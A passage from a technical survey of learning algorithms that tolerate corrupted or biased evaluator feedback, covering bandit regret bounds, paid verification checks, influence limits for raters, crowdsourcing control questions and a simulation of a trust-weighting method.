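Widening the intervals is the simplest repair. Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to the half-width of each interval, so that even if all the corruption falls on one action, the interval still covers its true value. The C in this rule is the corruption that the designer prepares for, and the learner pays for it whether or not any arrives. In the example with ten actions, and allowing a 1 percent chance of failure, the ordinary intervals separate after about 258 plays of each action. Preparing for C = 20 raises this to about 402 plays and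 the regret from about 1,160 to 1,810. Preparing for C = 100 takes 875 plays of each of the ten actions, which do not fit into 5,000 rounds, so the learner never finishes exploring. (Even the ordinary version costs far more than 31, partly because its intervals ignore the noise level, as UCB1's bonus does.)

Regret bounds that include C can mislead readers because C doesn't always mean the same thing. In some results it is the corruption that occurred, so setting it to zero gives the regret when every evaluator is honest, but in others it is a setting of the algorithm, like the tolerance level of a trimmed mean, and stays in the bound even when every evaluator is honest.

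The second design of Lykouris and colleagues avoids most of this extra regret. It runs two copies of the elimination method and, in each round, uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. If the designer prepares for C = 100, the slow copy runs in about one round in a hundred and is exposed on average to about one unit of the adversary's corruption, which slightly wider intervals can absorb. Whenever the slow copy drops an action, the fast copy must drop it too. With honest rewards, each copy incurs roughly the usual regret from exploring, so the total at most about doubles. The larger increase is in runs that are attacked, where the regret bound grows by a factor of order C times the number of actions, and by another logarithmic factor.

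If the designer doesn't know how large C might be, the third design runs about log T copies, each used half as often as the one before. Every copy can add its own exploration, so the honest-case bound has an extra factor of log T. A run of 5,000 rounds would have about twelve copies, but the twelfth would be used only about once, so the bound overstates the extra regret in short runs.

BARBAR, the algorithm in Gupta, Koren and Talwar's *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), never drops an action permanently. It works in epochs that grow about fourfold in length. In each epoch it plays an action in inverse proportion to the square of the gap it estimated in the previous epoch, and it ignores all older data. It therefore still plays bad actions occasionally, and corruption in one epoch has a limited effect on later ones. The corruption now adds to the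 regret bound instead of multiplying it, and the algorithm does not need C as an input. At C = 0, the bound on expected regret again has one more logarithmic factor than the classical bound.

That description leaves out a very large constant. BARBAR plays each action 1,024 × ln(8K log₂T / δ) times in its first epoch, where K is the number of actions, T the number of rounds and δ the allowed chance of failure. With ten actions, 5,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this comes to nearly 12,000 plays per action, so the first epoch would last some 118,000 rounds. The algorithm picks actions uniformly at random throughout that epoch, so its regret over 5,000 rounds would be about 2,250, the same as that of a learner that learns nothing. Gupta and colleagues chose the constant to make the proof work. Anyone who used the algorithm would presumably shrink it, but then the guarantee would no longer apply as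 stated.

### Algorithms for both worlds

Another family of algorithms comes from adversarial bandits, where the rewards need not follow a fixed distribution. The classic algorithms for that setting have regret of order √T even when the rewards are honest, while an ordinary learner's regret grows only with log T. Researchers have tried since 2012 to build a single algorithm that does well in both settings, and the penalty when rewards are honest has fallen. Zimmert and Seldin recount that one line of work added exploration to an adversarial algorithm and achieved regret of order (log T)³ with honest rewards, then (log T)². Their own algorithm, Tsallis-INF, achieves log T without the added exploration.

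Tsallis-INF keeps a running total of each action's estimated losses and picks actions at random, giving lower probability to those with higher totals. When it plays an action, it divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action (a refined version first subtracts a fixed amount), which keeps the totals correct on average. The probability of playing an inferior action is roughly proportional to 1/(ηD)², where D is the difference between its total and the best action's, and η is a learning rate that shrinks like 1/√t. With honest rewards, D grows like Δt, so ηD grows like Δ√t and the probability falls like 1/(Δ²t). Summed over T rounds, this gives on the order of ln T / Δ² plays of the inferior action, the same order as for an ordinary learner.

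For yes-or-no rewards near 50 percent and small gaps, the long-run bound for Tsallis-INF is within a factor of 2 of the Lai–Robbins limit. Zimmert and Seldin call this "arguably a small price" for the gain in robustness. The guarantee is much looser in short runs. In the example with ten actions and 5,000 rounds, the version with the best long-run constant has a bound of about 2,630, which is more than the 2,500 a learner would lose by playing an inferior action in every round. A simpler version has a bound of about 880.

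Tsallis-INF performed much better in simulations than the bounds. With honest rewards and average losses near 0.5, it clearly beat UCB1 and was only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, an undefended method that draws a plausible value for each action from what it has learned so far and plays the action with the highest value. The defence's honest-case cost is therefore negative relative to UCB1, but small and positive relative to Thompson sampling, the better undefended method.

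Like UCB1, Tsallis-INF explores at a rate that does not depend on how noisy the scores are. In the earlier example, where the panel's average has a variance of 0.01 and the actions differ by 0.05, its regret bound per inferior action is at least 20 ln T, while the lowest achievable value is about 1.5 ln T. Ito and colleagues fixed this with an algorithm that adapts its exploration to the prediction errors it observes, which has a bound of about 2.4 ln T in the same example. They put its guarantee when evaluators are honest at close to twice the best possible in general, and at most 2.5 times. A designer who combines a panel of evaluators with a robust learner needs an algorithm that adapts to noise in this way, or the learner will gain little from the panel's precision.

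### A constant factor, an extra logarithm or a change of order

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists later extensions of the corruption model to pairwise comparisons, several cooperating learners and linear bandits. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of d features and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, so the learner can learn about other actions by trying one. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) adapts elimination to this setting. If the learner does not know C, it starts with wide margins for dropping actions and narrows them as its epochs get longer. When C = 0, its regret is of order √(dT) up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible.

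Bogunovic and colleagues also found a case where a learner needs no special mechanism for protection. If the situations it faces are varied enough, a greedy learner, which always plays the action that looks best, is close to optimal with honest rewards and also tolerates corruption. The variety leads it to try different actions, so it still gets the evidence that would correct an early mistake.

Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2023), in *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms*, study auctions for advertising space in which the learner must discover which adverts draw clicks. Their mechanism explores at random in some rounds and uses the results to choose the advert it estimates to be worth most in the others. Corruption adds a term to its regret, but even without corruption the regret is of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary bandits. The higher order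 comes from the need to keep bids truthful, not from the defence against corruption. Advertisers might bid dishonestly to steer what the learner explores, and earlier work showed that no mechanism that keeps their bids truthful can do better than T^(2/3). A designer who already needs truthful bids can therefore tolerate corruption without a higher order of regret.

| Method | Order of regret with no corruption | Penalty for protection |
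|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals, Lykouris and colleagues | (log T + C)/Δ, with C the corruption prepared for | grows with C |
| Two copies, Lykouris and colleagues | log T / Δ | constant factor, about 2 |
| Many copies, Lykouris and colleagues | (log T)² / Δ | extra logarithm |
| BARBAR, Gupta and colleagues | (log T)² / Δ | extra logarithm and a very large constant |
| Tsallis-INF, Zimmert and Seldin | log T / Δ | constant factor, about 2 for small gaps and yes-or-no rewards |
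| Robust elimination, Bogunovic and colleagues | √(dT) | at most logarithms and constants |
| Random exploration, Xu and colleagues | T^(2/3) | change of order, unless bids must be truthful |

A constant factor of 2 doubles regret however long the run. An extra logarithm multiplies regret by about 8.5 at 5,000 rounds and 13.8 at a million, if the constants are the same. Going from √T to T^(2/3) multiplies it by about 4 at 5,000 rounds and 10 at a million. This increase exceeds that from the extra logarithm only after about 24 million rounds. Theorists rank a change in the power of T as the worst of the three, but over the few thousand rounds of a typical simulation an extra logarithm can add more regret, and constants like BARBAR's can add more than either.

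### Why low regret with honest evaluators limits tolerance

A learner protected against corrupted feedback must accept some extra regret when every evaluator is honest. A learner with low regret on honest rewards has to stop testing actions that look inferior. Lykouris and colleagues show that if a learner's regret on honest rewards is of order log T, it must go through a long stretch in which it tries the inferior action only a handful of times. An adversary who corrupts every reward before that stretch can make the best action look like the inferior one, and the learner then hardly plays it.

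Bogunovic and colleagues show that if an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most R with honest rewards, where R is no more than a sixteenth of the number of rounds, T, then there is a two-action problem in which a total corruption of 2R, unknown to the algorithm, makes its regret grow in proportion to T. For example, a total corruption of 200 can do this to an algorithm that guarantees a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds. Their adversary sees the learner's action before deciding how to corrupt its reward, which the adversaries of Lykouris and of Gupta cannot do. Evaluators usually have this advantage too, because they have to see an output to score it.

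Bogunovic and colleagues suggested that a learner might tolerate more corruption if it accepted a higher regret on honest rewards, and left the idea for future work. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, worked it out for dueling bandits, in which the learner offers two actions at a time and a person picks the better one. They make several assumptions:

- The actions are points in a bounded, convex region of d dimensions, for example settings of several dials.
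- The value of an action is strongly concave, meaning that it has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere by at least a certain amount.
- The chance that the person picks one action over the other depends smoothly and symmetrically on the difference in value.
- Corruption shifts the difference that the person perceives. Its total over the run is at most of order T^ρ, and the learner does not know ρ.

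The algorithm, RoSMID, compares its current action with a slightly different one and uses the person's choice to decide which way to move. Its step size is proportional to T^(−α), where the designer picks α between 0.5 and 1. Smaller steps make each answer count for less, so bad answers do less harm and good answers teach less. Cheng and colleagues prove that for some problems the honest-case regret is at least of order T^α. They also prove that regret under corruption is at most of order

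T^α + T^((1−α)/2 + ρ) + T^ρ

leaving out logarithms and the dependence on d. The algorithm tolerates corruption as long as this grows more slowly than T, which holds for any total corruption below the order of T^((1+α)/2).

With T = 10,000 and all constants set to 1, α = 0.5 gives an honest-case regret of 100 and a tolerance of 1,000. Raising α to 0.75 increases the regret to 1,000 and the tolerance to about 3,160. The tolerance is the square root of the product of T and the honest-case regret, so a tenfold increase in regret raises the tolerance only about threefold.

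Tolerance in this sense is weak, since regret just below the limit is still almost proportional to T. The full bound is a better guide to when the cautious setting, α = 0.75, is worth using. With α = 0.5 the bound is 100 + 11C, where C is the total corruption, and with α = 0.75 it is about 1,000 + 4.2C. The cautious setting gives the smaller bound only if C exceeds about 130. Below that, the designer accepts ten times as much regret in the honest case without getting a better guarantee.

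The proof compares two problems that an adversary can make indistinguishable. In both, an action has two nonnegative coordinates, a₁ and a₂, that add up to at most 1. In the first problem, the action's value is a₁ − ½(a₁² + a₂²), which is highest at (1, 0). The second problem adds a₂ to this value, which moves the peak to (½, ½). If an adversary in the second problem subtracts a₂ from every reward, the learner sees exactly what it would see in the first, so it stays near (1, 0) and loses about a quarter of a unit per round.

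The adversary's total corruption is the sum of the a₂ values that the learner plays. In the first problem, each round's regret is at least a₂², so if the honest-case regret is at most of order T^α, the sum of the a₂² values is too. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the a₂ values is at most of order √(T × T^α), or T^((1+α)/2), and that much corruption is enough to defeat the learner. The argument applies to any learner that observes rewards in this setting, and Cheng and colleagues extend it to comparisons by assuming a linear relation between value and choice. They had already shown that RoSMID withstands corruption below that limit, so its honest-case regret must be at least of order T^α on at least one problem.

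The square root comes from the curved peak. A small step away from the peak adds regret in proportion to the square of the step, while the corruption an adversary needs to disguise the result grows in proportion to the step itself. The learner can therefore gather evidence with little regret. When values are linear, as in the two-action problem of Bogunovic and colleagues, tolerance rises only in proportion to honest-case regret. Cheng and colleagues find the same proportional relationship for an older gradient method that does not need a curved peak. At its best setting, honest-case regret and tolerance are both of order T^(3/4), or 1,000 each at T = 10,000.

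Knowing how much corruption to expect helps, but a wrong guess still adds regret. If corruption fades at a known rate, RoSMID can set its steps to match and achieve regret of order √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger, which is the best possible up to logarithms. A designer who prepares for ρ = 0.75 uses the smaller steps of α = 0.75, and if the feedback turns out to be honest, regret is of order 1,000 instead of 100. The paper's main simulations, with five dimensions and 100,000 rounds, support the bounds under corruption. They all include corruption, so they do not measure the extra regret when feedback is honest.

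All of these lower bounds assume a single stream of feedback that the adversary can alter as a whole. If two of ten evaluators are biased, the other eight still report what they see, so the adversary cannot make two different problems look the same. The trade-off therefore does not imply that a median or a trimmed mean must change the order of honest-case regret. When the noise is independent around a shared true value, these defences only multiply that regret by 1/e. The trade-off does apply once biased evaluators control what the defence lets through, for example when most of the panel shares a bias, unless the learner also has some verified rewards that the adversary cannot alter.

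## Theory of checking: what it costs to let evaluators earn trust

Verified rewards let a learner avoid the trade-off between low regret and tolerance of corruption. But checking also takes resources, and the learner has to do most of it before it can know whether any evaluator is dishonest.

### Paying to see the true reward

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds checks to the ordinary bandit problem. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each action's average true reward stays fixed. An attacker sees the learner's chosen action and its true reward, and can change the reward to any other value in that range before the learner observes it. In any round, the learner can pay to see the true reward of its chosen action, for instance through an audit. Regret is measured in true rewards, so it is latent regret.

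Without checks, a simple attack defeats any learner with low regret on honest rewards. The attacker picks a poor action as its target, leaves that action's rewards alone and reports 0 for all the others. The target now looks best, by a margin equal to its true average reward. Over T rounds, a learner with regret of order log T will try the other actions only about log T times, and the attacker needs to tamper only then. With nine other actions and a target whose average reward is 0.5, this takes about 9 × ln T / 0.5² rounds, or roughly 500 in a million, ignoring constant factors. In the remaining rounds the learner plays the poor action and receives its true rewards.

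Rangi and colleagues also show that an attacker needs corruption of at least order log T to defeat the UCB algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to rarely tried actions, so once t is large enough, it has played every action at least ln(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it observes. This exploration adds to UCB's regret on honest feedback and gives it a little protection, but far too little against an attacker who can corrupt 500 rounds.

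### Explore with checks, then stop listening

Their simplest defence, Secure-ETC (for "explore then commit"), works in three steps:

1. The learner explores, for example by trying the actions in rotation, and pays for a check every time.
2. It stops exploring once the checked rewards identify the best action with a chance of error of at most 1/T.
3. It plays that action in every remaining round and ignores all further feedback.

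The attacker can't alter the checked rewards, and the learner doesn't use the others. A wrong choice in step 2 could lose up to 1 unit in each of T rounds, but it happens with probability at most 1/T, so it adds at most 1 unit to the expected regret. The learner can't decide in advance how long to explore, because the number of trials it needs depends on gaps it doesn't know.

For each inferior action with gap Δ, expected regret is at most of order ln T / Δ, and the expected number of checks is of order ln T / Δ². The regret bound has the same order as an ordinary learner's regret, so the attacker no longer affects the order of regret.

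The constant is less favourable. With honest feedback, Secure-ETC in this form has about twice the regret of the best undefended learner, not counting the checks. An ordinary learner plays the best action so often that its estimate of that action's average is almost exact, and it then needs about 2σ² ln T / Δ² trials of an inferior action. A learner that explores in rotation estimates the best action's average no more precisely than the others'. The estimated difference between two averages then has twice the variance, so the learner needs about 4σ² ln T / Δ² trials of each action.

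A panel of evaluators can make the comparison much worse. In the earlier example with ten actions, 5,000 rounds, gaps of 0.5 and ten honest evaluators, the undefended learner's regret was about 31. If each check gives the answer of one trusted expert who is as noisy as a single evaluator, with a variance of 1, Secure-ETC needs about 136 checked trials of each action. Its regret is then about 613, because it does not use the panel's ten honest judgements. The regret depends heavily on how noisy the trusted answers are. If a check reveals an action's value exactly, ten checks are enough and the regret is only 4.5.

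There is also a small chance that exploration lasts until the end of the run. The bound on expected regret still holds, but Rangi and colleagues offer an alternative, Secure-UCB, for designers who would rather mix exploration with exploitation. Its regret and number of checks are of the same order.

### Honest feedback does not save the checks

Secure-ETC makes its exploratory checks whether or not an attacker exists. No learner can safely skip such checks, even when the feedback looks honest.

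Rangi and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least order log T checks to guarantee regret of order log T against every attack. In their proof, the attacker replaces every reward with 0, so the learner gets information only from its checks. After N checks, its chance of choosing a wrong action is at least about exp(−Nd), where d measures how easy it is to tell the actions' reward distributions apart. This chance must fall to about 1/T late in the run, which takes about (ln T)/d checks.

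The same reasoning applies when every evaluator is honest. Suppose action A is best in the honest problem. In a second problem, where action B is best, an attacker could fake exactly the unchecked rewards that the learner sees in the first. Only the checks distinguish the two problems, so to achieve low regret in both, a learner must make enough checks in the honest one too. Like the earlier lower bounds, this one assumes an attacker who could control all unchecked feedback.

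These results hold the gaps fixed as the run gets longer. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, the number of checks needed grows much faster with the length of the run. Against an attacker with no limit on corruption, a learner with K actions and at most N checks over T rounds has regret of at least order T√(K/N) on some problem. Worst-case regret with honest rewards is of order √(KT), so fully recovering that rate takes about as many checks as there are rounds. In the hard problem, one action is better than the rest by about √(K/N), which is too little for N checks to detect reliably. With two actions and 200 checks, the gap is about 0.1, so a learner that picks the wrong action in 500,000 of a million rounds loses about 50,000.

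More checks reduce this loss, but if each check counts as one unit of lost reward, the sum of regret and checks is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3). Rangi and colleagues prove that no learner can get the sum below this order in the worst case. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, so with a few actions, a designer who prepares for the worst case makes thousands of checks on a panel that may be entirely honest.

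Secure-ETC also uses too many checks when the gap is very small. With nine inferior actions at a gap of 0.01, the formula ln T / Δ² gives about 1.2 million checks in total, which is more than the number of rounds in a million-round run. The learner would check every round to avoid a loss of at most 10,000. It would do better to limit its checks and commit to whichever action looks best when they run out.

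Secure-BARBAR, another algorithm by Rangi and colleagues, adds at most B checks to BARBAR and uses them on the first B/K plays of each of the K actions. Against an attacker who must act before seeing the learner's choice, the corruption term in the regret bound is proportional to the smaller of the total corruption C and T/√B, where T is the number of rounds, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, T/√B is 10,000, so the checks improve the bound only if total corruption exceeds 10,000. When there is no corruption, the learner still makes the checks, but its regret bound is no better than BARBAR's.

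### A fixed rate or a stopping point

Many systems check a fixed share of judgements for as long as they run. At 10 percent, a run of a million rounds takes 100,000 checks. A learner that stops checking needs far fewer. With nine inferior actions, each with a gap Δ of 0.2, summing ln T / Δ² over the actions for the same T of a million rounds gives 9 × 13.8 / 0.04, or about 3,100 checks, ignoring constant factors.

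For yes-or-no rewards near 50 percent, the variance is 1/4, so the factor 4σ² in the formula for exploring in rotation is 1. The total, including the best action's own trials, is then about 3,450. Cautious confidence intervals require more trials. The elimination method of Lykouris and colleagues took 258 plays per action in the earlier example, where this formula gives 34. A similar factor would raise the total here to about 26,000, which is still only about a quarter of the fixed-rate figure.

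The number of checks grows much faster with the length of the run under fixed-rate checking than under the stopping formula. Over ten million rounds, a 10 percent rate makes a million checks, while the stopping formula gives about 3,600, up from 3,100 for a run a tenth as long. Over 5,000 rounds, the same rate makes only 500 checks and the formula gives about 1,900. The two are equal at around 22,500 rounds, so an experiment with a few thousand rounds will favour fixed-rate checking.

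Stopping is safe only if the situation stays the same. Once Secure-ETC stops, it no longer uses evaluators' feedback, so evaluators who turn dishonest later can't mislead it, but it also can't detect that another action has become better. A system that stops checking its evaluators but keeps using their scores is riskier, because people can be honest while the checks last and biased afterwards. If a panel became biased halfway through a million rounds and led the learner to an action that was worse by 0.2 per round, the loss would be 100,000.

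Continued checks limit that loss. They test the evaluators rather than the actions, like the axiom checks in Epistemic Source Alignment. Suppose that 345 checks, the number per action in the example above, are enough to detect that the panel has become biased. If the system checks 10 percent of rounds, detection takes 3,450 rounds and the system loses 690 units in that time. If it checks 1 percent, detection takes 34,500 rounds and it loses 6,900 units, but it makes only 10,000 checks over the whole run instead of 100,000.

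The best rate depends on how likely the panel is to turn. If the chance is one in ten and each check costs one unit, the expected total cost is lowest at a rate of about 0.26 percent, or 2,600 checks. That is about as many as a learner that stops would make. The best rate falls with the square root of the run's length, so a rate that suits a short experiment will be too high for a long deployment. (If a check costs much less than a unit of reward, all of these rates go up.)

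### Newcomers with limited influence

A system can let each evaluator's influence grow as their judgements prove useful, instead of separating a checking phase from a trusting phase. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes such a rule, the Influence Limiter, for a recommender system, which uses other people's ratings to predict how much a target user will like an item.

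The raters arrive one at a time, and the system updates its prediction after each. It keeps a running balance for every rater, starting at a small amount, c/n. If the target later rates the item, each rater's balance rises or falls according to how far they moved the prediction towards or away from that rating. On the next item, the system scales down each rater's influence so that even the worst outcome could not take their balance below zero. No rater can therefore do more than c/n of net damage.

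A system is (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities cannot cause more than c of immediate damage, summed over all items. The designer chooses n and c to set the level of protection. The Influence Limiter meets this definition because n identities with a limit of c/n each can do no more than c in total. Immediate damage covers a rating's direct effect on the prediction, but not its effect on how the system interprets later ratings.

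An honest newcomer also starts at c/n, so the system ignores part of what they know. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information discarded from an honest rater is at most of order log(n/c), however many items that person rates.

The logarithm arises because a rater with more influence can earn more. *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) compares this to a gambler who always stakes a fixed share of their money. An honest gambler with better information than the market grows richer exponentially on average, so a small starting budget is not a lasting handicap. If an honest rater's balance grows by 10 percent per item, it takes about 72 items to rise from 0.001 to 1, and about 145 to rise from a millionth to 1.

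Resnick and Sami prove that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater, because an informed newcomer looks at first like someone who has guessed well.

A simplified example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose ratings are either right or wrong, the informed rater is always right, and an attacker has n identities that guess by tossing a coin. After k items, about n/2ᵏ of the guessers still have perfect records. The system can't trust everyone with a perfect record until this number falls to about c, which takes about log₂(n/c) items. With 1,000 identities and c = 1, that is about ten items, and the system has to give the informed rater little weight on all of them.

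If an attacker can create any number of identities, n has no upper limit, and neither does the number of ratings each person loses before earning trust. A system that withstood such an attacker would have to discard everything that genuine raters reported. But the loss grows slowly with n, and in the coin-tossing example it is 20 items for a million identities and 30 for a billion. Protection against a billion fake accounts therefore discards 1 percent of the work of someone who rates 3,000 items, but all the work of someone who rates only 20. A designer who has hired ten known people can set n to 10, which reduces the loss to three or four items.

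The Influence Limiter can check raters without collecting extra data, because the target user eventually rates many of the items. A learner that never observes the true reward has to collect equivalent information separately, though one check can test a whole panel if everyone on it has scored the same item. The order in which people rate also matters, because an honest rater who mostly confirms earlier ratings hardly changes the prediction and so gains influence slowly. However, the system also loses little by ignoring that person.

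Kutty and Sami measure regret against a learner that knows from the start which participants are honest. When everyone is honest, that learner is the best undefended learner, so their bound on regret also limits how much the defence loses in that case. The bound assumes that the system later observes the true parameters behind each item, which most systems never do.

### Reputation for groups with different tastes

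The Influence Limiter serves one target user, or a group that gets identical recommendations. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) considers a whole community. In each period, a user can accept or refuse a proposed interaction with a resource, such as a merchant, and receives a payoff between −1 and 1 for accepting. When all users are honest, the protocol "essentially matches" what they would achieve by pooling their data. It still works when most users are malicious.

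An earlier version, Christiano (2014), *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, gives an explicit bound on the loss. With N users and T interactions, any honest group's total payoff falls short of the best it could have had by at most order (NT²)^(1/3). This is k^(2/3) per user, where k is the number of interactions per user. At k = 1,000 this figure is 100, or 0.1 units per interaction, and at k = 1,000,000 it falls to 0.01 units per interaction. The bound holds for every honest group at once, so it also protects an honest minority with unusual tastes, whereas taking a median would let the majority outvote them.

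Adding an honest user raises this bound as much as adding a dishonest one, although an honest user usually lowers the average loss because the group shares it. The bound therefore does not fall to zero when every user is honest. Some of the remaining loss comes from finding out which resources are good, which would be necessary even without a defence. Christiano proves a lower bound of order √(NT), or about 32 per user at k = 1,000, using resources of unknown quality and no dishonest users. Ignoring constants, the extra loss from the defence when every user is honest could be anything from zero to the difference between 32 and 100.

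*Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) gives a sharper result for a learner that chooses between experts and then sees how well each would have done. The extra regret per user is roughly of order √(kα), where α is the fraction of manipulative users, so it disappears when there are none. A plain bandit with many actions is much harder, because each user's feedback covers only the action taken. Without assumptions about how similar users' rewards are, no algorithm can guarantee every honest group the benefit of pooling its members' feedback. With 100 actions, some group can lose a constant share of its reward over each member's first 50 decisions, which is hardly better than if the members had learned alone.

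### Control questions

Crowdsourcing platforms check workers with control questions, items with known answers mixed in among the real ones. Each control question takes an answer that a worker could have given to a real item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculate how many control questions are worth including. They model each answer with the same equation as Ghasemi and Crowley.

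Suppose that each worker answers ℓ items, k of them control questions. In the simplest method, the system estimates each worker's bias from the control questions, subtracts it from the other answers and averages the results. The variance of the final estimate is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

More control questions make the estimated bias more accurate, which reduces the first factor, but they leave fewer useful answers. The best number of control questions, k, is close to √ℓ. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) still gives this as the rule of thumb.

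On an honest panel, the plain mean of all ℓ answers has a variance proportional to 1/ℓ, so the formula also gives the premium.

| Answers per worker | Best number of control questions | Rise in variance on an honest panel |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 49% |
| 100 | 9 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 2.0% |

The premium is roughly 2/√ℓ, so it falls as each worker answers more questions. With 100 answers per worker, about half of it comes from the nine answers used for control questions. The other half comes from subtracting an estimated bias that is only noise, and a system that corrected only large, obvious biases would avoid most of that half. Estimating each worker's noise level as well as their bias raises the premium to about 41 percent for 100 answers, according to Liu and colleagues' large-sample formula.

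A second method also uses agreement between workers on the real items, and needs only about ℓ divided by the square root of the number of items in control questions. With 2,500 workers who each answer 100 of 2,500 items, two control questions are enough, for a premium of about 5 percent. But this saving depends on having the right model. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers and fitted a model that assumed no bias, almost half of all answers had to go to control questions, and the method still did worse than the simpler one.

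The tests also included two real panels. In one, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and all tended to guess too low. Comparing their guesses with known prices revealed this shared bias, which comparing the guesses with each other could not have done. In the other, 386 people predicted the point difference in 245 American football games. They showed no systematic bias but differed in accuracy, which makes them close to an honest panel. Weighting them by accuracy worked better than correcting each person's bias. A model that did both worked best when people answered many questions, but not always when they answered few, because it then fitted the noise.

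Checks can also be used to exclude people, and an honest panel loses more people when the test is short. *SemStyle* (2018), which describes a system for writing image captions in a chosen style, required raters hired through CrowdFlower to answer at least 70 percent of control questions correctly. An honest rater who is right 80 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of failing a ten-question test at that threshold, and about a 3 percent chance with fifty questions. The questions themselves can also be faulty. Workers consistently missed a few of those in *SemStyle*, and the researchers had to revise or remove them.

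Selecting workers can improve accuracy enough to justify the testing it requires if their reliability varies widely. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers, whose reliability averaged little better than a coin toss, and gave each of them ten control questions. A method that used the results to choose fewer than ten workers was more accurate than one that used as many as the budget allowed. If all 31 had been equally reliable, their scores would have differed only by chance, and dropping any worker would have reduced precision.

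Control questions are expensive to produce, because people usually turn to crowdsourcing when they lack known answers. Reusing a small pool doesn't work for long, because workers start to recognise the questions. CrowdFlower never showed a worker the same control question twice, so the size of the pool limited how much each person could do. At nine control questions per hundred answers, a worker would use up a pool of 45 after 500 answers.

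Better work can offset some of this expense. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes payment rules that depend on accuracy on the control questions, so that workers earn most by making an effort and answering truthfully. Honest people can be careless, and if such a rule makes them concentrate, it reduces the noise in all their answers. With 100 answers per worker, their noise variance would have to fall by about 18 percent to cancel the 22 percent premium.

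## A simulation with no biased evaluators

Ghasemi and Crowley tested a checking defence, Epistemic Source Alignment, on a panel with no biased evaluators. They had designed it for panels in which most evaluators are dishonest, and wanted to know whether it does harm when all of them are honest. They report that it performed almost as well as plain averaging, but they show this only as a curve on a graph. The rule that sets the weights can also strip honest evaluators of their influence by chance.

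### How the method sets its weights

All evaluators start with equal trust weights that add up to 1. In each round the agent takes an action, every evaluator scores it, and the agent learns from the weighted average of the scores. In some rounds, chosen at random, the agent also consults an "axiom", a trusted signal about the action. In one test, the agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid that contains lava. When it steps into the lava, the axiom gives −50, while the biased evaluators report only −1.

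At each check, the agent compares evaluator m's score, yₘ, with the axiom's value, z, and changes that evaluator's weight:

wₘ ← wₘ × exp(−η × |yₘ − z|)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again, so any influence one evaluator loses passes to the others. The learning rate η controls how fast this happens. At η = 0.5, a single check on lava multiplies a biased evaluator's weight by exp(−24.5), or about one 44-billionth.

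How much the rule lowers an evaluator's weight depends on the scale of the scores. The ten honest scores in the opening example run from 52 to 66. If the axiom gives the true value of 60, one check at η = 0.5 multiplies the weight of the evaluator who reported 60 by 1, the one who reported 61 by 0.61, and the one who reported 52 by 0.02. The effective number of evaluators, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, drops from 10 to 5. If the same evaluators had used a scale from 0 to 1, the check would have lowered no weight by more than 4 percent before rescaling.

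The axiom's value affects only the weights. The agent does not use it to estimate how good the action is, whereas Secure-ETC learns only from its checked rewards.

### The bandit test and its control

Ghasemi and Crowley ran a bandit test with 10 actions, 10 evaluators and 5,000 rounds, using 20 random seeds. They varied the share of biased evaluators from none to all, and the runs with none are the zero-bias control. The agent chose actions with UCB1, checked the evaluators with probability 0.1 per round (about 500 times per run), and used η = 0.5.

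The simulation compared the method with plain averaging and with Dawid–Skene. Dawid–Skene starts from the panel's majority answers, then alternates between re-estimating the evaluators' error rates and re-estimating the answers until both settle.

With 80 percent of evaluators biased, latent regret grew linearly under Dawid–Skene, as it did under plain averaging. Under Epistemic Source Alignment, it flattened out as the agent stopped trusting the biased majority. Consensus-based methods performed as well as possible with 20 percent biased, began to worsen at 40 percent, and collapsed at 60. Epistemic Source Alignment is therefore useful mainly when biased evaluators are close to a majority or more.

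With no biased evaluators, the method's regret stayed close to that of both plain averaging and Dawid–Skene. Ghasemi and Crowley call the marginal increase in regret "negligible" and attribute it to verifying axioms. They also conclude that the method does not wrongly penalise honest evaluators.

A small increase here would be easy to justify, since a learner that a biased majority steered to an action worse by 0.5 would lose up to 2,500 units over 5,000 rounds. But Ghasemi and Crowley give no figure for the increase, and they did not set a margin in advance for counting the methods as equal. The graph rules out a large increase under these settings, but it does not show whether the increase is 1 percent or 10.

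### How a free check can add regret

Verifying axioms cannot itself add regret in this algorithm. A check takes up no round, forces no action and subtracts no reward. The agent has already acted when it consults the axiom, and it would have taken the same action without the check. Any systematic increase in regret must therefore come from the changed weights. (A small gap between the curves could also be chance variation between runs.)

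Ghasemi and Crowley do not calculate how far the weights of honest evaluators move, but their settings are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose that ten equally accurate evaluators have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and that the axiom is exact. At each check, an evaluator's discrepancy is then the size of their own error in that round. It averages 0.80σ, with a standard deviation of 0.60σ. The average is the same for everyone and cancels when the agent rescales the weights. The chance differences do not cancel. They add up like the steps of a random walk, so after k checks the evaluators' total discrepancies have a standard deviation of 0.60σ√k. Multiplying by η gives the spread of the logarithms of the weights:

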